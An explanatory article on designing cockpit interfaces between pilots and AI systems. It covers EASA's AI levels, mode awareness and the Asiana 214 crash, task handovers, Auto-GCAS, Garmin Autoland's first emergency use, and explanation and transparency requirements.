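# Designing interfaces between pilots and AI systems: communication, situation awareness and alerts

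## What pilots need to know in flight, and where AI is entering the cockpit

Pilots of modern aircraft spend much of a flight supervising machines. An autopilot holds height, speed and track, a flight management computer calculates the route, and warning computers monitor the engines, fuel and hydraulics. The crew and these machines exchange information through an interface made up of displays, lights, sounds, voices and controls. Developers are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to this equipment, in systems that advise pilots, share their tasks or sometimes act for them. Designing these interfaces is part of human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and make mistakes when they work with machines. Pilots have been misreading and overtrusting conventional automation for decades, so the field has many past cases to draw on.

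### Two pilots and their displays

An airliner's pilots divide their work between two roles. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path and the aircraft's systems, talks to air traffic control and checks what the other pilot does. A captain can take either role and commonly swaps with the first officer from one flight to the next.

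Each pilot has a primary flight display, which shows the aircraft's attitude, speed, altitude and heading. A strip along the top shows the active modes, which are settings, such as "hold altitude", that determine how an automated system behaves. A navigation display next to the primary display maps the route, weather and nearby traffic. Screens in the middle of the panel show engine readings and diagrams of the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems. Most crews also have an electronic flight bag, a tablet for charts and performance calculations.

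Faults appear on the central screens. Boeing calls its alerting system EICAS (engine indicating and crew alerting system), and Airbus calls its ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitor). In both, computers compare sensor readings with set limits, and a reading beyond its limit brings up a short line of text, often with a light and a sound. A red warning means the crew must act immediately. An amber caution means they must be aware immediately and act soon, and an advisory means they should be aware and may have to act later. ECAM then lists the procedure's steps under the name of the fault and shows a diagram of the affected system. On Boeing aircraft, the crew usually follows the message to a checklist, on paper or on a screen.

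Such a system can report only what its sensors and limits catch. In their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* for Europe's aviation regulator, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) judged that the hardest faults to detect are those that trigger no alert and produce wrong data within the normal range. Their example is a false position caused by GPS spoofing, in which someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals. Pilots must then rely on their training, experience and alertness to notice the fault.

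### Situation awareness, workload and reliance

If a twin-engined airliner leaks fuel on its right side while crossing an ocean at night, a pilot might learn of it from an alert, from watching the fuel quantities over time, or from a growing difference between the tanks. Rutten and colleagues point out that the location of the leak may not be clear at once.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. Most of the field uses this three-level definition, which comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. In the example, perception is noticing that the right tank holds less fuel than the left. Comprehension is adding the fuel remaining to the fuel the engines have burned, finding that the total is less than the load at departure, and understanding that fuel is leaving the aircraft. Projection is working out that the aircraft can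 no longer reach its destination but can reach an island airport to the south.

Pilots can read their instruments correctly and still misunderstand the problem. In August 2001 the pilots of Air Transat Flight 236, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, saw a fuel imbalance and opened the valve that lets fuel from one side feed the other. The imbalance was caused by a leak, so opening the valve let fuel from the intact side leak out too. Both engines stopped, and the captain glided the aircraft to the Azores.

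Workload is how much of a pilot's mental capacity the current tasks take up. The leak raises it quickly because the pilots have to run a procedure, choose an airport, call a controller and brief the cabin crew. Pilots this busy tend to skip checks, and the fuel sum is an easy one to skip.

A digital assistant is an AI system that supports the crew with information, advice or delegated tasks. Suppose one labels the problem an imbalance and suggests opening the valve. If the crew open it, they are relying on the assistant, which is appropriate when it is right and harmful when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other evidence. Here it would mean opening the valve without doing the sum, even though the screens show every figure needed.

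Researchers measure pilots' situation awareness, workload and visual attention in several ways. In SAGAT, the situation awareness global assessment technique, they freeze a simulation, blank the displays and score pilots' answers about what is happening and what will happen next. With NASA-TLX, the task load index, pilots rate a task on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Eye tracking records where pilots look, for how long and in what order, though a pilot can look straight at a number and not take it in.

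### How learned systems differ for the person using them

A conventional fuel alert follows a rule that an engineer wrote and a pilot can look up: if the tanks differ by more than a set amount, show the message. Developers of a machine-learning system instead fit a model to examples, perhaps thousands of recorded flights with and without leaks. The resulting model consists of many numerical parameters, which a pilot cannot read as rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) listed this "black box" problem among its main concerns in the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, since opaque models are harder to verify than rule-based software. In the cockpit, a pilot who cannot predict what the system will do has trouble recognising when it does the wrong thing.

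The output is also an estimate. "Leak" may be the model's best guess among several candidates, and the same word on the screen could mean that a leak is almost certain or only about as likely as not. Rule-based alerts can also be wrong, for instance because of a bad sensor, but a pilot who knows the rule can trace the alert back to the sensor.

The third difficulty is unfamiliar conditions. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that machine-learning systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality or the model itself, and that people may trust their outputs too much or too little. For example, a leak detector trained on one engine type might perform poorly on another without any indication on the display. EASA therefore wants developers to define each AI system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it has been shown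 to work.

Developers accept these drawbacks because written rules can't cover every situation. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, said in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace it* that existing cockpit automation works within a narrow scope, and that the newer systems are designed for a broader range of unexpected situations. Training data are likely to be thinnest for those situations, so crews may have the least reason to rely on the systems when they most want help.

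### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI applications by who decides and who acts. Its concept paper defines Levels 1 to 3 and their subdivisions, and the 2026 conference paper adds a Level 0 below them. The last column of the table illustrates the definitions with the leaking tank, but these classifications are not EASA's.

| Level | Division of work | With a leaking tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | A model sorts fuel-flow recordings in the background; nothing reaches the crew |
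| 1A: human augmentation | AI improves the information; people decide and act | The display highlights that the right tank is emptying faster than the engine burns fuel |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | AI supports the choice of decision and action; people decide and act | The assistant ranks likely causes and diversion airports |
| 2A: cooperation | AI carries out tasks in an agreed division of work, under human oversight | On the captain's order, the system loads the diversion route and turns the aircraft |
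| 2B: collaboration | People and AI pursue a shared goal and reallocate tasks as they go | The system takes over the performance calculations, and changes the plan when the crew object to the runway |
| 3A: advanced automation, safeguarded | AI decides and acts; a person monitors | The aircraft diverts by itself while someone on the ground watches |
| 3B: advanced automation, unsupervised | AI decides and acts without human involvement | The aircraft diverts and lands with nobody supervising |

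For interface design, the largest step is from Level 1 to Level 2. At Level 1, a bad suggestion has no effect unless a pilot acts on it, whereas a Level 2 system can select and carry out actions by itself. The crew keep full oversight, can override the system at any time and remain accountable, but the ability to override is of little use if they haven't noticed what the system is doing.

### What exists at the end of 2026

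The AI that pilots can already buy is modest. In July, ForeFlight, whose flight-planning software many pilots carry on a tablet, launched ClearNOTAMs. It turns coded notices about closures and hazards into plain-language summaries and keeps the original text alongside, according to AVweb. This product would be at about Level 1A. The company's newer AI agents are for airline staff who schedule crews and manage disruption, not pilots. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) counts more than a dozen companies working on AI-related cockpit products, with some general aviation products already on the market. Its examples include PlaneDNA, which digitises maintenance records, and Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses vision to detect collision hazards.

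Of the systems in service, Garmin's Autoland goes furthest in acting for a pilot. It can choose an airport, fly there and land. It is older, programmed automation, but it raises the same questions as AI about who is in control. Over 1,700 aircraft are equipped with it, according to King Air Magazine. The first real use came on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 turboprop flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's statement, quoted by The Air Current, the aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft then flew to an airport near Denver, broadcasting its position, and landed. Garmin built Autoland for a pilot who can no longer fly, but AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reported that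 neither pilot was incapacitated. Controllers had little way of knowing that, because the pilot had lost communication with them, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) statement carried by ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

Flight trials have gone further with AI itself. On a demonstration flight that CNN described, the Merlin Pilot system flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined utility aircraft, from Rhode Island. A language model processed instructions from a mock controller and answered by radio in a synthetic voice. When the test pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft turned. The system also flew the approach to touchdown in a slight crosswind. Its developer, Merlin Labs, reports hundreds of test flights, is seeking FAA certification, and has a US Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring the technology to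 C-130 transports. One journalist's flight with a company crew is weak evidence of how well an ordinary pilot would manage with the system in difficult conditions.

The largest group is research prototypes, such as AIR-DA, DARWIN and a Stanford copilot, which are built to help crews when a flight departs from plan. Another prototype, FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists that EASA picked from 50 entries for a contest in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). FORDEC is a decision routine that airline crews already use: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. CORDIS's *Next generation aircraft autonomy technologies for cockpit / pilot assistance applications* describes a more ambitious, publicly funded European call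 for technology that a single pilot could control without a human co-pilot on board, though the work would go only as far as laboratory validation.

Regulation partly explains the gap between prototypes and products. In 2024 EASA said it would not at first accept learned components at the two most demanding assurance levels, which cover functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA's general rules for AI are still proposals, and its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the first decisions for 2027.

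### The dispute over reduced-crew operations

If an AI assistant can do part of a pilot's job, people will ask whether the aircraft still needs two pilots. One proposal, extended minimum crew operations, would let one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. Single-pilot operations would go further, with one pilot handling the whole flight. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for extended minimum crew operations.

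The manufacturers argue that existing automation already makes long stretches of cruise manageable for one person, and that better-organised rest would benefit pilots. Another argument is that flights could need fewer pilots. Fortune (2022) reported that Airbus was studying whether two pilots could replace three on long-haul flights. EASA's Andrea Boiardi told Reuters (*European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030*, 2023) that the proposal excluded pilots with medical conditions or too few hours from flying alone. Only the most advanced aircraft, such as the Airbus A350, would qualify.

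AI developers cite safety to argue for their systems. Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that human error still causes 80% of accidents. That figure excludes accidents that pilots prevent, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen with one fewer pilot in the cockpit. George makes a narrower claim, that AI should work alongside human pilots and build trust.

The pilot unions reject both proposals. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) in North America and the international federation IFALPA lead a campaign called Safety Starts with 2, which the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined in December 2026. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argued that each pilot checks the other's actions, shares the work in an emergency, and can fly the aircraft if the other is incapacitated. The European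 Cockpit Association (ECA) adds that putting economic gain first has tended to harm flight safety. None of these groups opposes AI as such. In a joint paper, IFALPA and ECA accept that AI can strengthen decision-making, as long as it supports pilots and people keep full control.

The study that EASA commissioned from the Dutch and German aerospace centres is more useful than statements from unions, which have jobs at stake, or manufacturers, which have aircraft to sell. Rutten and colleagues examined whether having one pilot fly alone during cruise could be as safe as having two fly throughout. They used interviews, a large survey and two sets of simulator experiments, one in an A320 and one in an A350, and concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

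Cross-checking was one reason. In one scenario, a pilot alone at the controls picked the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through FORDEC together. The researchers found no technology or procedure that replaces cross-checking by a second pilot. An aircraft system might check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.

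Pilot incapacitation can be hard to detect. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. No single instrument available to the project could measure every form of it, and software that looks for illogical inputs can't detect it during a quiet cruise, when no inputs are due. A lone pilot may also be tired. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

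The resting pilot is a limited backup because sleep inertia, the impairment that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. A sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet leaves only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot must wake, understand what has happened and put on a mask in that time.

Some results were more favorable to the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not the solo segment had been cut short. However, the experiment had few participants, and in the interrupted case the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of their planned support systems, so the study could not take them into account. It shows that nobody has made the safety case for solo cruise, but it doesn't rule out that someone could. The researchers expected no cost savings unless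 regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' duty time, and they saw no sign of that. This is hard to reconcile with the staffing argument and with the unions' description of the plan as cost-cutting.

In September 2026 the FAA stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of single-pilot Citations in a lighter certification category. Both groups had one pilot, so the figures don't measure how a second pilot affects safety. The difference might come from the aircraft or from pilot training, for which the FAA found falsified records.

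In 2023, EASA was considering allowing limited solo cruise as early as 2027. After the study, it said that its rulemaking would concentrate on advanced flight deck technology for two-pilot crews. This could later include a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, but EASA will consider new crewing concepts only once such technology has been shown to improve safety in normal two-pilot operations.

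## Showing what the AI is doing and who is in control

Pilots learn an autopilot's current mode mainly from a few capital letters at the top of the primary flight display. These mode annunciations show how the automation is controlling speed, direction and height. In a Boeing 747-400, for example, VNAV PTH (vertical navigation, path) means that the aircraft is following the vertical route in its flight management computer. The label gives only the present mode, so pilots must work out why the mode changed and what it will make the aircraft do ten minutes later.

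Status pages show the state of the equipment, such as which pumps are running, which valves are open and which systems have failed. They do not show what working equipment is about to do, so an autopilot that will miss the start of its descent looks the same as one that will descend on time. A task list shows the remaining tasks and, if the aircraft has a digital assistant, can also show whether the pilot or the assistant is responsible for each one. It may not show whether work on a task has started.

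### Why pilots miss mode annunciations

In 2007 Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of how airline pilots watch the mode annunciation labels. Twenty experienced 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reports that the pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the primary flight display and 25% looking at the navigation display. They looked at the mode annunciations 2.5% of the time. An average glance at an annunciation lasted 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other instruments on the same display.

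Pilots also rarely noticed when a label was wrong, so their short glances may not simply mean that the labels are quick to read. Once in the climb and twice in the descent, the researchers displayed a mode that would not normally appear at that point. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the label each time, but only one pilot, on one occasion, realised that it was wrong. The test was hard because the aircraft's behaviour stayed the same, so a pilot who checked speed and height would have found nothing wrong.

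Another trap did affect the flight. When the pilots entered a new cruise altitude, the automation changed to a mode called VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft does not start down at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots corrected this in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the mode label but did not correct the problem. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised. They may not have registered which version of the mode was active, or may not have known what it does. A brighter label might help a pilot who never looks at it, but the pilot would still need to know what the mode does.

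How often pilots look at the mode annunciations varies between experiments. Sarter's review includes a 2006 study by Björklund and colleagues, in which 12 professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with Boeing 737 displays. The pilots never looked to verify about 40% of the 418 mode changes, and they did not check changes they had made themselves significantly more often than automatic ones. Dill and Young (2015) recorded much more attention in a NASA simulator, where crews flew approaches with bad weather, equipment failures and other complications. At least one pilot was looking at the annunciations about 12% of the time.

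Sarter concludes that pilots tend to watch the aircraft's speed, height and attitude more than the mode labels. This is sensible, but pilots can detect a wrong mode from those readings only once it has begun to affect the flight.

A second pilot may miss the same things as the first. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots. As the pilot flying looked less at the primary flight instruments and more at the navigation display, the pilot monitoring did the same. Jarvis suggests that some accidents blamed on too little monitoring may instead come from both pilots monitoring the same thing.

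### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. A trainee captain was flying, the pilot monitoring was an experienced captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traces the loss of speed to a mode change that none of them noticed.

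The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. The altitude set on the autopilot panel was above the aircraft, so the automation began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. He then lowered the nose.

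Asiana's procedures required pilots to call out their mode selections. A callout would have given the pilot monitoring a second way to learn of the change, but the pilot flying made none. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the investigation, places the selection just before the pilot monitoring set the flaps, so his attention was probably on them.

At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct approach speed, so a quick look at the speed alone would have been reassuring. But the engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when about 700 would have kept it on the path. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow. They began a go-around below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

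The NTSB found that the pilot flying had misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle share control of speed, and had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control. The HOLD annunciation was accurate, but a pilot who expects the automation to control speed could easily take it to mean that the speed was being held. A label such as "speed not controlled" would have made the consequence explicit, though nobody can know whether this crew would have read it.

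The autothrottle's mode also depended on the flight directors, which display guidance for pitch and bank. Each pilot has one, with its own switch. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed to a speed mode and kept the aircraft at 137 knots. The company had an informal practice of turning both off and then one back on, but the pilot monitoring followed it only loosely, and the two were never off together.

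The accident had causes beyond the display. The NTSB placed the crew's handling of the descent first among the causes and listed fatigue, weak training and the complexity of the automation as contributing factors. Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described the automation inadequately, and the NTSB called for a simpler design. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruise.

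### Showing who has each task

Asiana's crew had to keep track of an autopilot and an autothrottle. A digital assistant could have many more tasks and trade them with the pilot during the flight. EASA warns in its concept paper that a pilot may assume the AI will do a task that is the pilot's responsibility, leaving it undone. It therefore wants developers to show the pilot exactly who is responsible for every task.

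In objective HF-09, EASA asks for a system that can change this division of work, or accept a change, during the flight. The change might be large, such as the pilot handing over radio communication for the rest of the flight, or small, such as the system running a single check while the pilot talks to a controller. In either case, EASA wants the pilot to stay involved enough to react.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a teaming display as part of DARWIN, a European project on digital assistants. The display lists pending tasks and shows whether the pilot or the assistance system should do each one. It can assign tasks automatically, for example according to how well the pilot is currently performing, and the pilot can change the assignments by hand.

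In June and July 2025, DLR tested two versions of the display with 19 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator. In the less automated version, the pilot had to approve every proposed change in the division of tasks and chose from several options when a decision came up. The more automated version changed the division of tasks without confirmation and recommended a single solution, which the pilot could accept or reject. The pilots faced four flight situations, once with the display and once without it. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements, recorded their decisions about tasks, and studied workload and situation awareness.

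According to DLR (2025), initial results show that the display can support a pilot flying alone for part or all of a flight. DLR gave no figures and did not report which version worked better, which is what a designer would most want to know. Because DLR was testing its own product, its favourable conclusion needs figures to support it.

Dividing the work also means deciding what to leave with the pilot. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025), a Hong Kong Polytechnic University experiment, 24 cadet pilots flew the cruise in an A320 simulator under three arrangements: full automation, automatic thrust switched off, and fully manual flight. Brain recordings indicated that the cadets concentrated more and were less drowsy with automatic thrust off than under full automation. They also reacted significantly faster, without a significant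 rise in workload.

One plausible reason is that a pilot who sets the thrust has to keep looking at the airspeed. The experiment used cadets, though, and experienced pilots on a long night flight may respond differently. A modest rise in workload could also have gone undetected with only 24 people. A designer would still have to decide what happens to the manual task when an emergency suddenly gives the pilot too much to do.

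### The steps of a handover

An assistant might take over the radio during a busy descent because the pilot asks it to, or because software estimates that the pilot is overloaded and proposes the change. According to CORDIS, DARWIN has two monitors. One detects drowsiness, sleep and obvious incapacitation, and the other estimates the pilot's current and upcoming task load along the route.

EASA wants the crew to be told before an AI system does anything that will affect the conduct of the flight. Its example is a system that can lower the undercarriage, which changes the aircraft's performance. Early notice also reduces the chance of startling the crew.

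The pilot then consents or can veto. EASA's objective HF-04 builds on the existing practice of one person checking another's decision. Where procedures require such a check, the AI system must be able to request it from the pilot. The request must arrive early enough for the pilot to intervene, and through a channel the pilot isn't already using. For instance, it should appear on a screen if the pilot is listening to a controller.

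A transfer should leave the task with exactly one owner. If a controller calls while radio duties are being transferred, a badly designed system could produce two replies or none. Confirmation should therefore show that the new owner has started work, not just that somebody accepted the request. Similarly, EASA says that when a system that converses by voice has to fall back on screens or keys, it must confirm that the fallback is working and provide a way to return to speech.

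The interface must be designed as carefully for taking a task back from the AI as for handing it over. A pilot who takes over radio communication from the AI needs to know the current frequency, the controller's last instruction, and whether any other tasks have also returned to the pilot.

Designs differ most in what happens if the pilot does nothing. The table compares three designs, including Auto-GCAS, a US Air Force system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground.

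| Design | If the pilot does nothing | Where it fits | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent first | The task stays where it is | The pilot is alert and has time to consider | Useless if the pilot is unconscious; frequent requests encourage approval by reflex | DLR's less automated version |
| Act unless vetoed | The system takes the task | Waiting for an answer could be dangerous, but there is time to object | The pilot may not notice the change | DLR's more automated version; Garmin Autoland |
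| Act at once | The system has already acted | Only seconds remain | An unnecessary activation disrupts the flight | Auto-GCAS |

Asking for consent adds work, even though it looks like the safest choice. EASA expects slips (accidentally carrying out the wrong action) to matter more as pilots have to acknowledge and approve more of what an AI system does. A system that acts unless vetoed avoids those requests, but the pilot has to notice when the automation changes state, which was the problem in Asiana 214. The eye-tracking results suggest that a small label is a poor way to signal a change that the pilot should be able to stop.

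### Auto-GCAS: acting at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) entered the Air Force fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. It is conventional programmed automation. When it detects that an F-16 is about to hit the ground, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The designers intended it for pilots who have become disoriented or lost consciousness under high g-forces. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which don't help an unconscious pilot. A disoriented pilot may misread them or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre.

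*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the design rules for Auto-GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Ranking the system's purpose last makes sense because fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground and can switch Auto-GCAS off. If it kept interrupting their missions, many probably would switch it off and lose its protection.

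To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the interval in which the system must start its recovery. It begins when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and ends at the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would just clear the ground. This interval might be one and a half seconds, for example.

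Measuring the margin in time was new. Earlier projects had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because an aircraft diving steeply at 1,000 feet may have almost no time left, while one flying level at the same height may be in no danger.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what made them trust the system. Their trust depended most on the system not activating unnecessarily. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in testing, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched the one they had learned in training. The study doesn't establish how ordinary squadron pilots would respond, because it interviewed only test pilots and one of the researchers belonged to a test force at Edwards.

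Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of field research for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. The pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree and kept a healthy scepticism. They also did not think that an activation damaged a colleague's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Although this is the manufacturer's own count, recovered aircraft are much stronger evidence than favourable interviews.

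Auto-GCAS acts so late that the pilot has no time to consent, but it does give notice on the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's forward view. Two chevrons appear there and move towards each other as the aircraft approaches an activation. Test pilots reported that the chevrons helped them anticipate what the system would do. The chevrons also show how much margin remains, and Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use them to fly closer to the ground. Ho and colleagues likewise found that the chevrons had the potential to change how pilots fly. Pilots who used them to fly lower would be using up margin that the designers meant for emergencies.

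### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Autoland takes over for the rest of a flight, so a conscious crew has time to disagree with it. The crew was conscious during Autoland's first emergency use, aboard a King Air that lost cabin pressure in December 2025. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and left the system in control, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* adds that there was some confusion at first, and that the pilots chose to monitor the system because flying conditions were complex.

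Their choice was reasonable, since it left them free to deal with the oxygen and the pressure failure. But people on the ground heard a different account. Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado* reports that the automated radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation". Denver7's *In a first plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology* also said that the pilot had been incapacitated.

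A loss of pressure at high altitude makes pilot incapacitation likely but doesn't prove it. A broadcast such as "automatic landing in progress, pilot condition unknown" would have matched the evidence. The mistake seems to have done no harm, because controllers would have given the aircraft priority either way. Such a mistake could matter more if a pilot recovered and took back control while controllers were still planning around Autoland's route.

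The aircraft's operator provided the explanation for leaving Autoland engaged. The safe landing shows that the system could complete the flight in a real emergency with two conscious pilots ready to step in, but not how easily they could have taken over close to the ground or how well they understood the system's plan.

### When the AI itself fails

The system may also have to hand a task back because something has gone wrong with it. EASA's objective HF-06 covers complex, abnormal situations such as system failures and extreme weather. Under this objective, an AI system should recognise when it is not functioning, when it is functioning but its output is inappropriate, and when it could function but the information it relies on is unreliable.

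The crew's response depends on what has gone wrong. If an assistant that calculates landing distances stops working, the pilots do the calculation themselves. If it has been producing wrong answers, they must also reconsider any decision based on them. If its input data is unreliable, other equipment that uses the same source may also be affected. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, flight-control software acted on false readings from a faulty sensor.

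Under HF-06, the system should also provide a diagnosis, the root cause, a way to resolve the problem and the likely consequences. To illustrate the root cause, EASA says that an AI system issuing spoken air traffic control clearances should be able to detect that its transmitter is dead and that aircraft are not receiving its messages. The right solution may be to withdraw the AI system altogether. The crew must then know what information and help they will lose, because EASA expects that they won't foresee every consequence themselves. The system must also take account of the crew's arguments, such as a pilot pointing out that a fuel gauge is broken.

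Inappropriate output is probably the hardest condition to detect, because the fault may lie in the same model that is supposed to report it. If a fuel-leak detector checks its output by rerunning the same faulty calculation, it will repeat the error, so it needs an independent check, such as the fuel sum that pilots can do themselves. EASA sets the goal here but does not prescribe a method.

Even a perfect fault detector would not have helped the crew of Asiana 214, because their autothrottle had not failed and none of EASA's three conditions applied to it. It was in a mode that did not control speed, and the only indication of this was the word HOLD.

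## Showing what the AI intends and why

Transparency is how much a system shows of its state, intentions, reasons and limits while it is in use. A digital assistant could show its reasons and what it expects to happen next, which a mode label such as HOLD leaves out. But while pilots read this information, they are not looking at anything else.

### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. It applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to what a person needs to know about an automated agent. Level 1 is the agent's current actions and plans, level 2 is its reasoning, and level 3 is the outcomes it projects, including how uncertain they are. These levels are unrelated to EASA's levels of AI.

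Suppose an airliner is flying west towards a line of thunderstorms, and its digital assistant proposes a route around them. The table gives an invented example of what each level would add to the display.

| SAT level | Pilot's question | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| 1: actions and plans | What is it proposing? | Turn left 25° at 14:20, pass south of the storms, rejoin the route at 14:55. Waiting for approval. |
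| 2: reasons | Why? | The planned route meets storms at 14:35, with tops at 41,000 feet. The northern way round is longer. Radar picture is 4 minutes old. |
| 3: projected outcomes and uncertainty | What happens if we accept? | Arrival 3 minutes later, 130 kg more fuel used, 2,900 kg left at landing. If the storms drift south, a second turn adds about 5 minutes. |

Each level helps the crew catch a different kind of mistake. With the plan alone, they can compare the new route with their own weather radar. The reasons might show that the assistant is using an old radar picture or has ignored airspace that a controller has just closed. The outcomes might show that the aircraft would land with too little fuel for another delay.

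In Endsley's model, a person needs all three levels for full situation awareness, but the SAT model doesn't assume that a display must always show all three. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues explain in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* that someone short of time may need only the plan and its outcome, and that reading the reasons could delay the decision too long.

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, written by the model's developers, reports that operators consistently performed better as agents became more transparent. The experiments simulated a robot in an infantry squad and groups of uncrewed vehicles, so the operators were not also flying an aircraft.

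### What EASA asks of an explanation

An explanation is information for the crew about how the AI reached an output. EASA calls this "operational explainability" and covers it in objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17 of its concept paper. EASA sees a need for special explanations starting at Level 1B, where pilots base decisions on the AI's suggestions. At Level 1A, it considers existing rules for cockpit displays sufficient.

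Under EXP-10, the developer works out which outputs need an explanation. A suggested radio frequency that the pilot can check against a chart probably needs less explanation than a suggested diversion airport.

An explanation must be clear (EXP-11), meaning that the pilot can perceive it correctly and understand it during a task. It must also be relevant (EXP-12), so that the pilot can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests content such as the AI's goal, its data sources, the circumstances it considered, the weight it gave each factor, and any trade-off between cost and risk. In the storm example, a captain might object to the southern route after learning that the assistant chose it to save fuel and not because it was smoother.

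The right level of detail (EXP-13) depends on the pilot's expertise, the situation and the pilot's trust in the system. EASA expects pilots who trust a system to accept less detail. They probably will, but giving them less would be risky, because a pilot who trusts a system too much most needs the detail that would expose a mistake. Under EXP-14, if the system allows customisation, pilots should be able to set the level of detail. The designer can also fix a default or let the system adjust the detail within set limits.

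EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover the timing of explanations. Like the notice of a handover, an explanation should come before any action that affects the flight. Information about long-term strategy can come while the system is acting. If time is critical, the explanation can wait until afterwards. The crew should also be able to ask for an explanation or more detail. In the storm example, the crew should see the planned turn before the aircraft makes it. If the aircraft had to turn at once to avoid a collision, the explanation could come afterwards.

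EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as a form of explanation, which it calls latent explainability. A pilot who knows how a system normally behaves can often work out its reasons without reading anything. The familiar recovery manoeuvre of Auto-GCAS is an example.

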